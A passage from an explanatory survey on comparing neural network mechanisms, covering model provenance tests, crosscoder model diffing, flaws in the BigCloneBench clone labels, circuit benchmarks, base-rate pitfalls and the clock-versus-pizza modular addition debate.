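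The second test can also locate shared parts. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by removing parts of Llama 3.1-8B and training the result further. Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other showed which of the larger model's 32 layers had probably supplied the smaller one's 28. The units that survived in the first layer came from all over the larger model's first layer rather than from one block. An interpretability researcher could use these layer matches to find where a known circuit should be in the smaller model, then test whether it still works there.

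Neither test can distinguish a base model and its fine-tune from two fine-tunes of the same base model, because both pairs look related. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to recover more of the family tree from the weights alone, and reports that earlier approaches often fail to distinguish lineages. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) finds that traces of a model's random starting weights survive training and can act as a fingerprint of its seed.

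### Reading the order of the training data

Sometimes an investigator can query a suspect model but cannot access its weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this case that uses the order in which the original model saw its training data. Language models tend to remember recent examples slightly better than older ones, and some of this pattern survives fine-tuning.

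The developer of the original model measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text in a sample of the original's training data. If texts from later in training tend to get higher probabilities, the suspect probably derives from the original. Some texts are easier to predict than others, but the developer can correct for this by subtracting an unrelated model's scores. Because the developer shuffled the training data at random, an independent model's scores can match the training order only by chance, so the test gives an exact p-value.

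The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but they can be detected with enough texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was at most 1 in 100 million for all but six. They also found strong evidence that one widely used Pythia model had been trained on a different version of the dataset than its documentation states.

The problem is harder when the only evidence is text that the suspect model has written. One test counts phrases in that text that also occur in the training data, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another retrains the last part of the original model on reshuffled data and checks which version best predicts the text. It can work with a few hundred tokens but takes much more compute. All of these tests require the training data in its original order, which many developers keep private.

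The shuffled order of training data is close to an ideal birthmark because it has nothing to do with how to solve any task. For the same reason, it can't show whether two models share a mechanism. Two models could learn the same circuit from the same texts in different orders, and the test would correctly show no connection between them.

### Comparing two versions

Once someone knows that one program derives from another, it is useful to find out what changed. BinDiff, a widely used tool for comparing compiled programs, starts by matching functions with distinctive features, such as an unusual pattern of branches. It then uses these matches to find others. If two matched functions each call only one unmatched function, the two called functions are probably counterparts. Security analysts use the results to find which functions a software update changed and work out which flaw it fixed.

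A base model and its fine-tune seldom need this matching step, because their parts are still in the same places. But fine-tuning can change every weight, so a list of changed parts may include the whole network. Researchers therefore move parts or activations between the models to see which changes matter.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave an early example in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. The task was to name the object in a particular box, given a prompt that described seven boxes. In Llama-7B they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that works mainly by position. Some heads locate where the prompt mentioned the right object, and others use that position to retrieve it. The team then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, without adjusting the circuit.

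| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with all weights adjustable | 82% | 72% |

The base model's circuit kept 88% to 97% of the fine-tunes' accuracy, while random sets of heads of the same size scored at most 1%, so the circuit clearly survived. But it supplied only 7 of the 16 points that Goat gained. When the team searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly all of the original 72. Containment of the old circuit in the new one is therefore close to 1, while the Jaccard overlap can't exceed 72/175, or 0.41.

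The added heads appeared to do the same jobs as the old ones. The team also copied activations from the fine-tunes into Llama-7B as the models ran on the same prompt. Replacing the outputs of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tunes. Llama-7B could use these activations without translation, which suggests that the models still stored the information in much the same form.

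Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved the existing mechanism rather than replacing it. They acknowledge that they studied one task and three fine-tunes. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) note that such studies chose tasks the base model already did well. They instead use mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning helps a lot. If the base model can't do a task at all, it may have no mechanism for the fine-tuned model to inherit.

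### A shared dictionary for two models

Patching works best when researchers already know which behaviour to study. To search for unknown changes, they can use a crosscoder, a feature dictionary trained on two models at once. Each entry stands for one concept and has two directions, one for each model. On a given text, the strength of entry j is the same number, f_j, for both models. Leaving out constant terms, the crosscoder approximates their activations as

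$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

If an entry has a long direction in the chat model and one of length zero in the base model, it looks like a concept that chat training introduced. Researchers put this on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

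A value near 0.5 means that both models use the concept about equally, and a value above 0.9 counts as chat-only.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many entries classified as chat-only exist in both models. They attribute the misclassification to the training penalty, which increases with the length of each direction so that the crosscoder uses few entries to represent each text.

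One resulting error is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a true length of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and training minimises the squared error plus 0.8 times the length. For the chat model, the best length is 0.6. For the base model, the cost of using length d is

$$(0.4 - d)^2 + 0.8d = 0.16 + d^2$$

This is lowest when d is zero. The true value of Δ is 0.8, but the crosscoder gives 1, as if the base model lacked the concept entirely.

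The other error, latent decoupling, occurs when a crosscoder stores a shared concept as separate chat-only and base-only entries instead of one entry with two directions. The penalty is the same either way, so training does not favor the single entry. The team found pairs of supposedly exclusive entries that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues take the chat direction of each suspicious entry and calculate how much of it best explains the base model's activations. They divide this amount by the corresponding amount for the chat model. A ratio near zero supports the claim that the concept is new, while a ratio near one means the concept is equally present in both models.

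In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only entries, most of which had at least one of these problems. A version that limits the number of active entries instead of penalizing length largely avoided them. Its chat-only entries included ones for false information, personal questions and several triggers for refusing a request.

A clone detector can also report false differences, but an engineer can check them by opening both files. A researcher can't look up whether a network has a concept, so errors in the dictionary are harder to notice. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy test in which it was known which factors were shared and which were exclusive. One apparent difference between shared and exclusive factors showed up with 1,024 dictionary entries for 700 factors, but disappeared with 4,096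 entries for 450 factors.

### Newer ways to find what changed

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for features that the models don't share. The paper compared several methods on ten models, each fine-tuned for a narrow behaviour such as keeping a secret word. The new method found a relevant feature in all ten, while the best earlier method succeeded in six. The type of crosscoder that Minder and colleagues recommend succeeded in only four or five, depending on its settings, so a remedy that works for broad chat training may miss a narrow change.

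*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different layouts, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their units can't be matched by position, so the dictionary has to learn the correspondence from 100 million pairs of activations on the same text.

A new feature in a fine-tuned model's dictionary could come from the fine-tuning or from the text used to build the dictionary, since researchers usually use different text for the base model's dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control that starts with a dictionary for the base model and adapts it in three ways: to the base model reading the fine-tuning data, to the fine-tuned model reading the original data, and to the fine-tuned model reading the fine-tuning data. A feature is likely to come from the fine-tuning only if it appears in the third case and not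 in the other two.

Other methods use only the two models' next-token probabilities. *Diff Mining* (2026) finds that small shifts in these probabilities can reveal what fine-tuning taught, even on unrelated text. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) recovered specific facts that fine-tuning had implanted, whereas a leading activation-based method gave only a vague description of the topic. They also recovered a fictional person whom another language model had invented while writing the training data. That detail would make a good birthmark because an unrelated model would be unlikely to contain it.

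These methods help auditors, but most of their successes concern what a model learned. A fine-tune could learn a new fact while retrieving it with the base model's old circuit, or keep all its answers while changing how it reaches them. Probabilities alone can't distinguish these cases. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tries to describe internal changes in ordinary language, using a tool that turns activations into text. The tool was trained only on the original model, but it has to interpret activations from the fine-tune.

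### Why a common origin is not enough

A fine-tuned model is likely to keep its base model's mechanisms. Fine-tuning starts from a network that already works and usually takes far less computation than the original training. Improving an existing circuit should often be easier than building a new one. The results from Prakash and colleagues fit this expectation.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tests whether a fine-tune's later layers work equally well after the base model's early layers or depend on changes that fine-tuning made earlier in the network. Zhou cuts both models at the same layer and runs all four combinations of early and late layers. The score is the logit of the token the fine-tune prefers minus the logit of the token the base model prefers.

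Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, replacing the base model's late layers with the instruction-tuned model's raised this score by an average of 0.76 when the early layers came from the base model and 2.44 when they came from the instruction-tuned model. The difference, 1.68, measures how much the effect of changing the late layers depends on changing the early ones. Adding a step to align the two models' internal axes hardly affected this result, which supports the assumption that parts stay in the same positions after fine-tuning.

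Fine-tunes of the same base model varied widely in how much their late layers depended on changes to the early layers. On mathematical prompts, OpenMath2's late layers raised the score by 3.43 when they followed the base model's early layers and by 3.28 when they followed OpenMath2's own, so they hardly depended on the earlier changes. On a common set of 1,400 prompts, the dependence ranged from −0.54 to 2.20 across seven fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B. These models differed in training data and methods, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment.

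In that experiment, models learned to answer in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One group received ordinary instructions, and the other received made-up codes such as "::DAX::". Both groups had the same questions, target answers and training settings. Both used the right format at least 99.8% of the time, but the models that learned codes depended more on their own early layers. The difference averaged 5.56 logits for Qwen3-4B and 4.18 for Llama-3.1-8B, and it was positive for all six pairs of training runs.

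This is good evidence that a common base and identical target answers don't determine how a model divides the work between its layers. It is weaker evidence that the models use different algorithms. A model that already links the word "JSON" to the format has less to learn than one that must learn what a code stands for, and both may then write the JSON in the same way. The hybrid networks also combine halves that were never trained together, so their behaviour may not reflect what either model normally does.

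An auditor who knows which base model a network was fine-tuned from can still save a lot of work by starting with the base model's circuit. The next step is to repeat the interventions on the fine-tuned network, especially for behaviour the base model didn't have.

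## Checking the comparison against known answers

Researchers can test a comparison method on pairs whose answers they already know. Clone detection has a very large collection of such pairs, BigCloneBench, but many researchers have used it for a purpose its answers don't fit.

### How BigCloneBench got its answers

Svajlenko, Roy and colleagues released BigCloneBench in 2014 to measure recall, the share of real clones that a detector finds. Its code comes from about 25,000 open-source Java projects. The team chose 43 common tasks, such as copying a file, and searched for functions that might do them. Judges then looked at one function at a time and decided whether it did the task. The team expected this to be less subjective than asking whether two functions were clones.

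A program then paired all the methods accepted for the same job and recorded each pair as clones. For copying files, 3,084 methods from the search and six model examples produced 4,772,505 pairs. The whole dataset has about 8.9 million clone pairs, and nobody on the team checked them as pairs.

Under their instructions, the judges could accept a method as an example of a task even if it also did unrelated things. One method uploads a file to a server, so they accepted it as an example of both copying a file and connecting to a server. BigCloneBench therefore counts it as a clone of every method accepted for either task.

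Machine-learning researchers later used the dataset to train and test tools that detect code that does the same job. About 95% of its clone pairs are in the category with the least similar text, where the two methods share fewer than half of their lines or tokens after normalisation. Many papers treated these pairs as semantic clones.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul checked 406 of them, chosen at random within each job. Each first decided alone whether the two methods in a pair had the same main purpose, and then they discussed their disagreements. They accepted only 27 pairs as clones. After allowing for how common each job is, they estimate that 93.9% of the pairs in this category are mislabelled, with a 95% confidence interval of 91.5% to 96.2%.

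Some of the original labels were wrong. The sample contained 779 different methods, and both authors thought that 219 of them didn't do the stated job at all. Two methods labelled as transposing a matrix calculate distances between points and generate a random graph.

Generating the pairs automatically multiplied these mistakes, because one wrongly labelled method in the file-copying group appears in 3,089 pairs. Likewise, if someone labels 100 networks by the algorithm each has learned and then pairs them all, one wrong label affects 99 pairs.

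### High scores for the wrong reasons

A detector can do well on BigCloneBench without recognising what code does. Only about 3% of the labelled pairs are non-clones, so calling every pair a clone gives an F1 score of 98.4%. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of reported matches that are real.)

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also review a 2022 study in which Yu and colleagues trained a simple linear model to compare only the names used in the code. It did about as well as leading neural detectors. When Yu and colleagues replaced the names with neutral ones, the neural detectors' F1 scores fell by 16% to 27%. This suggests that the detectors relied heavily on names, although the faulty labels make the size of the effect uncertain.

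Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul judged that the mislabelling could weaken claims made in 128 of 179 papers that used the dataset. They didn't retrain any detectors on corrected labels, so they can't tell which of those claims are false.

Their estimate also depends on requiring both pieces of code in a pair to have the same main purpose. Someone searching for any code that copies a file might reasonably accept many of the pairs they rejected. The two authors were already critics of the dataset, and they acknowledge that this could have biased them. However, when they counted every pair they had initially disagreed on as a real clone, the estimate was still 84.4%.

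BigCloneBench remains a standard test for Type-1, Type-2 and ordinary Type-3 clones, which the critique doesn't cover. Traditional detectors' scores on the disputed category may even be too low, because correctly rejecting a pair mislabelled as clones counts as a miss.

### How far people agree

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul initially agreed on 89.7% of the 406 pairs. Both rejected most pairs, so they would have agreed on about 80% even if each had rejected as many pairs at random. Of the 65 pairs that at least one of them called clones, they agreed on only 23.

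More than half of the authors' disagreements were about methods that compute secure hashes, such as MD5. They had to decide whether a difference in text encoding, for example, changed the task or only how a method carried it out. People comparing networks must also decide which differences belong to the mechanism.

BigCloneBench had only one judge for 88% of its methods, and judges disagreed on 14.5% of the methods that had more than one. The experts in the workshop study by Kapser and colleagues disagreed mainly because they used different criteria.

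SeSaMe, a smaller dataset, provides individual judges' ratings for 857 pairs of methods. The judges rated the similarity of the methods' goals, operations and effects separately. Interpretability researchers could likewise ask separately whether two networks compute the same intermediate values and whether they use those values in the same way.

### Learned detectors on unfamiliar code

A learned detector may do well on the functions it was trained on and badly on others. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul mention a 2025 study by Kitsios and colleagues, who trained detectors on code for one task in BigCloneBench and tested them on code for the others. The F1 scores fell, but mislabelled pairs may account for some of the drop.

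Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul tested seven recent embedding models, which are language models that turn a piece of code into a list of numbers. They measured how often each model gave a random clone pair a higher similarity than a random non-clone pair. The models did this 94% to 100% of the time on six datasets designed for functional similarity, but only 73% to 81% of the time on BigCloneBench.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show how well language models handle unseen functions. The models may have read some of the code during training. In most of the six datasets, matching pairs also solve the same programming problem while non-matching pairs solve different ones, so a model may often be able to tell them apart by recognising the topic. That wouldn't help it distinguish the summing loop from the formula n(n + 1)/2.

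### Testing with known edits

Engineers can avoid much of this disagreement by making the clones themselves. Svajlenko and Roy (2020), in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking*, include a mutation and injection framework among the seven benchmarks they review. This kind of test works as follows:

1. Copy a piece of code from a real program.
2. Make a known edit, such as renaming a variable or adding a statement.
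3. Insert the original and the edited copy into a larger program.
4. Run the detector and check whether it reports the pair.
5. Repeat with other pieces of code, and count the share found for each kind of edit.

The last step can show which kinds of edits a detector handles poorly. For example, a detector might find nearly all the renamed copies but miss most of those with an added statement. However, the edits are artificial and may differ from the ones programmers usually make.

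This test measures only recall, so a detector that reported every pair would get a perfect score. A test for networks should therefore have two sides. Changes that preserve the mechanism should leave the similarity score high, and changes to the mechanism should lower it. The following changes are suggestions by analogy with the software tests:

| Change | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Reorder a layer's hidden units and adjust the next layer to match | Unchanged |
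| Rescale ReLU units and undo it in the next layer | Unchanged |
| Train a new network, from another seed, to follow the same procedure | High |
| Train a network to follow a different procedure that gives the same answers | Low |
| Fine-tune the network until it uses a different procedure with the same answers | Low |

The networks in the last two rows must give the same answers as the original, because otherwise a score that measures only behaviour could pass. The third and fifth rows are included to detect scores that measure only common origin.

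The fifth row is probably the hardest to produce, because someone has to confirm that the procedure really changed. It would also help to replace a mechanism in stages and check that the score falls as more of it changes.

### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

The closest published work to this makes known edits to circuits rather than to networks. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with circuits that earlier researchers had described or built. They replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of each circuit with components from outside it, keeping the circuit's size the same.

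They then checked a common measure of faithfulness, which compares a circuit's output probabilities with the full model's while replacing the signals from outside the circuit. For each pair of edited circuits, they asked whether the more faithful one also matched the full model's answers more often on new prompts. (For a task about comparing years, they counted correct answers instead.)

When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the measure ranked the worse circuit higher in 4% to 8% of pairs on four tasks in ordinary language models. Some of these mistakes hardly matter. On the John and Mary task, the average loss was only 0.33 percentage points, or one answer in 300, in pairs that included the original circuit. But when Geng and colleagues replaced the signals with zeros on the task about years, the measure ranked the worse circuit higher in 53% of pairs, and the average loss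 was about 26 points.

They attribute this to the unusual inputs a circuit receives when everything around it changes. They selected 100 persistent mistakes and restored some of the full model's signals, which reversed the preference in 96.

These tests cover only behaviour. Still, someone who uses such a measure to choose a circuit from each of two networks could end up comparing two poor descriptions.

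### Networks with known mechanisms

Researchers can also build a network that implements a program they have written. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two main kinds of instruction. One kind changes the value at each position separately, and Tracr usually turns it into an MLP block. The other moves information between positions, and Tracr turns it into an attention head.

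One of their programs calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x. For the input "xacx", an MLP block first marks each x, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled network stores the marks and the fractions in separate coordinates of the residual stream.

The mechanism in a Tracr network is easy to check but unlike that of a trained network. Most of the weights are zero, and each variable has coordinates that nothing else uses. A method that matches single units could therefore do much better on Tracr networks than on trained ones, where several variables may share the same units.

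Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic versions. Their collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for the John and Mary task. They assign each step of the program to a part of the network, then train the network to meet three conditions:

- It gives the right answers.
- Replacing the value in an assigned part with one from another input changes the answer as the program predicts.
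- Replacing the value in any other part leaves the answer alone.

The third condition is necessary because networks trained without it also used parts outside the intended circuit.

The weights of the finished networks look much more like those of ordinary trained networks, but the networks are very small and each performs only one task. Setting activations to zero also revealed effects from parts outside the intended circuits. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean the intended circuits aren't entirely accurate, although many researchers consider this kind of test unreliable.

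A later benchmark, described in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), adds descriptions of what 163 components do in 84 such circuits. These descriptions could help test methods that match components by role.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses more realistic models. It covers four tasks, including arithmetic and school science questions, in GPT-2 small and three newer language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark measures how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. It also includes a fifth model, made in the style of InterpBench, whose circuit for the John and Mary task is known.

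The two kinds of test can disagree. Patching each connection individually produced some of the best circuits for GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task, with an error of 0.02 compared with 0.75 for random circuits. In the model with the known circuit, the same method ranked a real connection above a false one only 28% of the time, worse than guessing, compared with 81% for the best method. These results come from different models, and Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this method because it is slow. Even so, good results on behaviour don't guarantee that a method finds the right connections.

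All these benchmarks test explanations of single networks, but researchers could use the same tools to make pairs of networks. Two networks trained on the same program, with its steps assigned to different heads, would be a known match, while two trained on different programs with the same outputs would be a known difference. The 600 networks that Sun and Toneva used to calibrate Congruity already include both kinds of pair. Makou and colleagues' small transformers, which learned both to copy and to recall a table, provide known differences that arose in ordinary training.

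### Extracting a circuit more than once

Even with a good benchmark, a single extraction can mislead. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary network with one in which 75% of the weights were forced to zero. The ten highest-scoring attention heads in the two networks overlapped a lot when a fixed rule chose between heads with tied scores, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke the ties at random.

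Suppose the same 20 head positions are tied in both networks, and a researcher keeps ten from each. Always keeping the lowest-numbered heads gives an overlap of 1, but only because of the numbering. If the researcher chose at random, the two sets would share about five of their roughly 15 distinct heads, an overlap of about 0.33.

The order of the models by circuit size was more stable, and stayed the same when Sheng and Fu extracted their most compact circuits again. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition based on MIB, found that combining several methods or filtering out components with unstable contributions was particularly effective.

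### When most pairs don't match

A test with low error rates can still be wrong most of the time when it reports a match. Suppose only 1% of pairs truly match, and a test catches 90% of them but also raises false alarms on 5% of the others. For 10,000 pairs, the results would be:

| | Test reports a match | Test reports no match |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs that match | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 pairs that don't | 495 | 9,405 |

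The test reports 585 matches, and only 90 of them, about 15%, are real. Its negative results are right 99.9% of the time.

On a benchmark where half the pairs match, about 95% of the matches reported by the same test would be correct. Researchers often balance their benchmarks this way, so precision on a benchmark may be a poor guide to precision in a real search.

In searches for matching heads, the share of pairs that truly match can easily be below 1%. Two models the size of GPT-2 small have 144 heads each, which makes 20,736 possible pairs. If every head had one true partner, 0.7% of the pairs would match, and about 11% of the reported matches would be real.

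Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share of reported matches that are real to about 65% in the first example. But showing that the rate is that low takes many known non-matches. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still make no mistakes on 60 independent non-matches about one time in 20. To rule out a rate of 0.5% with the same confidence, a researcher would need about 600 non-matches with no mistakes. Pairing the same few networks repeatedly doesn't provide that many independent cases.

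Running a second test on the reported matches can also help, but only if its errors differ from those of the first. If similar inputs can cause both tests to report a shared mechanism where there is none, they will tend to produce the same false positives.

### A checklist for reporting a comparison

1. Definition: state the kind of sameness, the level of description, the inputs, the direction and the tolerance. Describe a result that would count as a mismatch.
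2. Controls: give the scores for a rearranged copy of one network, for separately trained networks known to share a mechanism, and for networks that behave alike but are known to use different mechanisms.
3. Chance level: give the score for random circuits of the same size and type, or for untrained networks reading the same inputs. Report how many candidates the search considered and roughly what share of them should match.
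4. Threshold: choose the cut-off before seeing the results, using separate networks with known answers. Report how many true matches it catches and how many false alarms it raises.
5. Repeated extractions: extract each circuit several times, with new prompts and random tie-breaking. Report how much the circuits from one network differ from each other as well as how much they differ from the other network's.

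## Networks that learned modular addition as a worked case

In modular addition, numbers wrap around when they reach a fixed limit, the modulus. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 4 + 11 is 3. Small networks can learn the task perfectly, and with a modulus of 59 there are only 3,481 pairs to check. Interpretability researchers often use it to test their methods. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used it to see whether tensor similarity could track a network's training. Yet researchers still disagree about whether two of the best-known networks trained on modular addition share a mechanism.

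### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. It memorised those pairs first and only much later began to get the others right, a delay that researchers call grokking.

They concluded that the trained network turns numbers into angles. Its embeddings, the lists of values it assigns to the inputs, contain the cosine and sine of each number's angle. For a modulus p and a whole number k, called the frequency, the angle for a is w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/p. If α is the angle for a and β is the angle for b, the network adds them using two identities from school trigonometry:

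$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer.

On the twelve-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 4 is at 120° and 11 is at 330°. Their cosines are −0.5 and 0.87, and their sines are 0.87 and −0.5. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, so its angle is 90°, or 3 hours. The answer 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87 and 9 scores −1.

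With a modulus of 113, neighbouring answers would be much harder to separate, because the right answer would score 1 and the next one 0.998. The network avoids this by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

A sum of this form accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

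### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had its attention fixed to always weight both inputs equally. They concluded that the first network uses what they call the Clock algorithm, adding angles as Nanda and colleagues describe, and that the second uses a different method, which they call Pizza.

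The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. For 4 and 11 on the twelve-hour clock, this is (0.18, 0.18), which lies at 45°. Doubling that angle gives 90°, so the answer is again 3. The clock method has to multiply values that depend on the two inputs, but the pizza method needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value.

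The methods give slightly different scores:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the halfway point's distance from the centre. Both 1 + 2 and 4 + 11 equal 3 on the clock, but the factor is 0.97 for the first pair and 0.26 for the second, so the pizza method produces a much weaker signal for the second. It fails completely for numbers opposite each other, because their halfway point is always the centre. For example, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both pairs have the same halfway point. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but near-opposites cause similar trouble. Networks can reduce the problem by using several frequencies, since numbers opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

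Zhong and colleagues proposed two measurements to tell the methods apart. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between the effects of small changes to the two embeddings on an answer's score, averaged over a sample of inputs and answers. The pizza method adds the embeddings first, so changing either should have the same effect. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, compared with its variation overall:

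$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of the standard deviation among pairs with } a-b=d}{\text{standard deviation among all pairs}}$$

A value near 0 means the score depends almost entirely on a − b.

| Measurement | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 100% | 91.4% |

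For the last row, the team kept only the three main circles in the embeddings. With a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed when the inputs differed by particular amounts, as the pizza formula predicts.

After the team isolated each circle, the pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The two formulas share a factor, so the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variation in even a perfect pizza network's scores, and someone who tried only the clock formula could easily have accepted it.

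### Between the two methods

To see what determines which method a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary and constant attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to use the pizza method, and those with mostly ordinary attention tended to use the clock method, with a fairly sharp change between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to use the clock method. The team suggests that widening a network helps its linear layers more than its attention.

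Architecture doesn't completely determine the method, though. After several attempts, Zhong and colleagues obtained a very wide network with fully ordinary attention that scored 0.995 for gradient symmetricity and 0.156 for distance irrelevance, so it counts as a pizza network. They also think some networks use the clock method on some circles and the pizza method on others. Such a network would have an intermediate score, and a researcher would need a cut-off to give it a single label. Zhong and colleagues describe distance irrelevance below 0.4 as typical of pizza networks and above 0.4 as typical of clock networks.

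The dispute over clocks and pizzas concerns a minority of the networks in the study, since many fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the main experiments and at most 12% of the transformers with two, three or four layers passed the team's strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

### Matrices or cosets

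Another dispute concerns networks that combine permutations, which are ways of reordering items. Five items have 120 permutations, and applying one and then another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and the numbers in modular addition also form one.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. The network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the score for c is

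$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the algorithm becomes the one that Nanda and colleagues found.

In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues trained on permutations of five items, two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Removing the activations that matched the larger family's matrix products raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Networks trained from other seeds often used different families. They therefore argue for weak universality, in which networks share general principles but not particular circuits.

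Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly all the neurons sort permutations into cosets, which are equal-sized sets that don't overlap. One coset might contain every permutation that moves item 1 to place 3.

A neuron can use cosets to check whether two permutations, applied in turn, move item 1 to place 5. It compares the place where the first permutation puts item 1 with the place from which the second moves an item to place 5. If both are place 3, for example, item 1 ends up in place 5. The neuron gives each place a different number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and subtracts one place's number from the other's. The result is zero only when the places match.

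Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in one trivial case that uses a single number instead of a matrix. They also showed that sorting into cosets would produce most of the patterns that Chughtai and colleagues had reported. For example, an answer's score would rise with the number of cosets it shares with the right answer, and this number is correlated with the matrix score.

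The strongest evidence came from replacing every ReLU, which discards negative numbers, with an absolute value, which keeps their size. If zero means a match, it shouldn't matter whether a mismatch gives a positive or a negative number. After the change, the average loss across 128 networks fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix explanation gives no reason to expect this improvement.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) partly reconciled the two explanations. They found that the networks do contain the matrix patterns, but use them to permute a small, fixed set of vectors, and that the neurons' weights come from these vectors.

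To test this explanation, they turned it into a program that reads a network's weights and guarantees a minimum accuracy without trying every input. For permutations of five items, it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The two earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee, which is good evidence that both left something out. The new explanation may also be incomplete for the other 55% of networks.

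### A single abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks, pizzas and ordinary MLPs all use one algorithm at a more abstract level. They compare it to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer implements it with a linked list or a queue.

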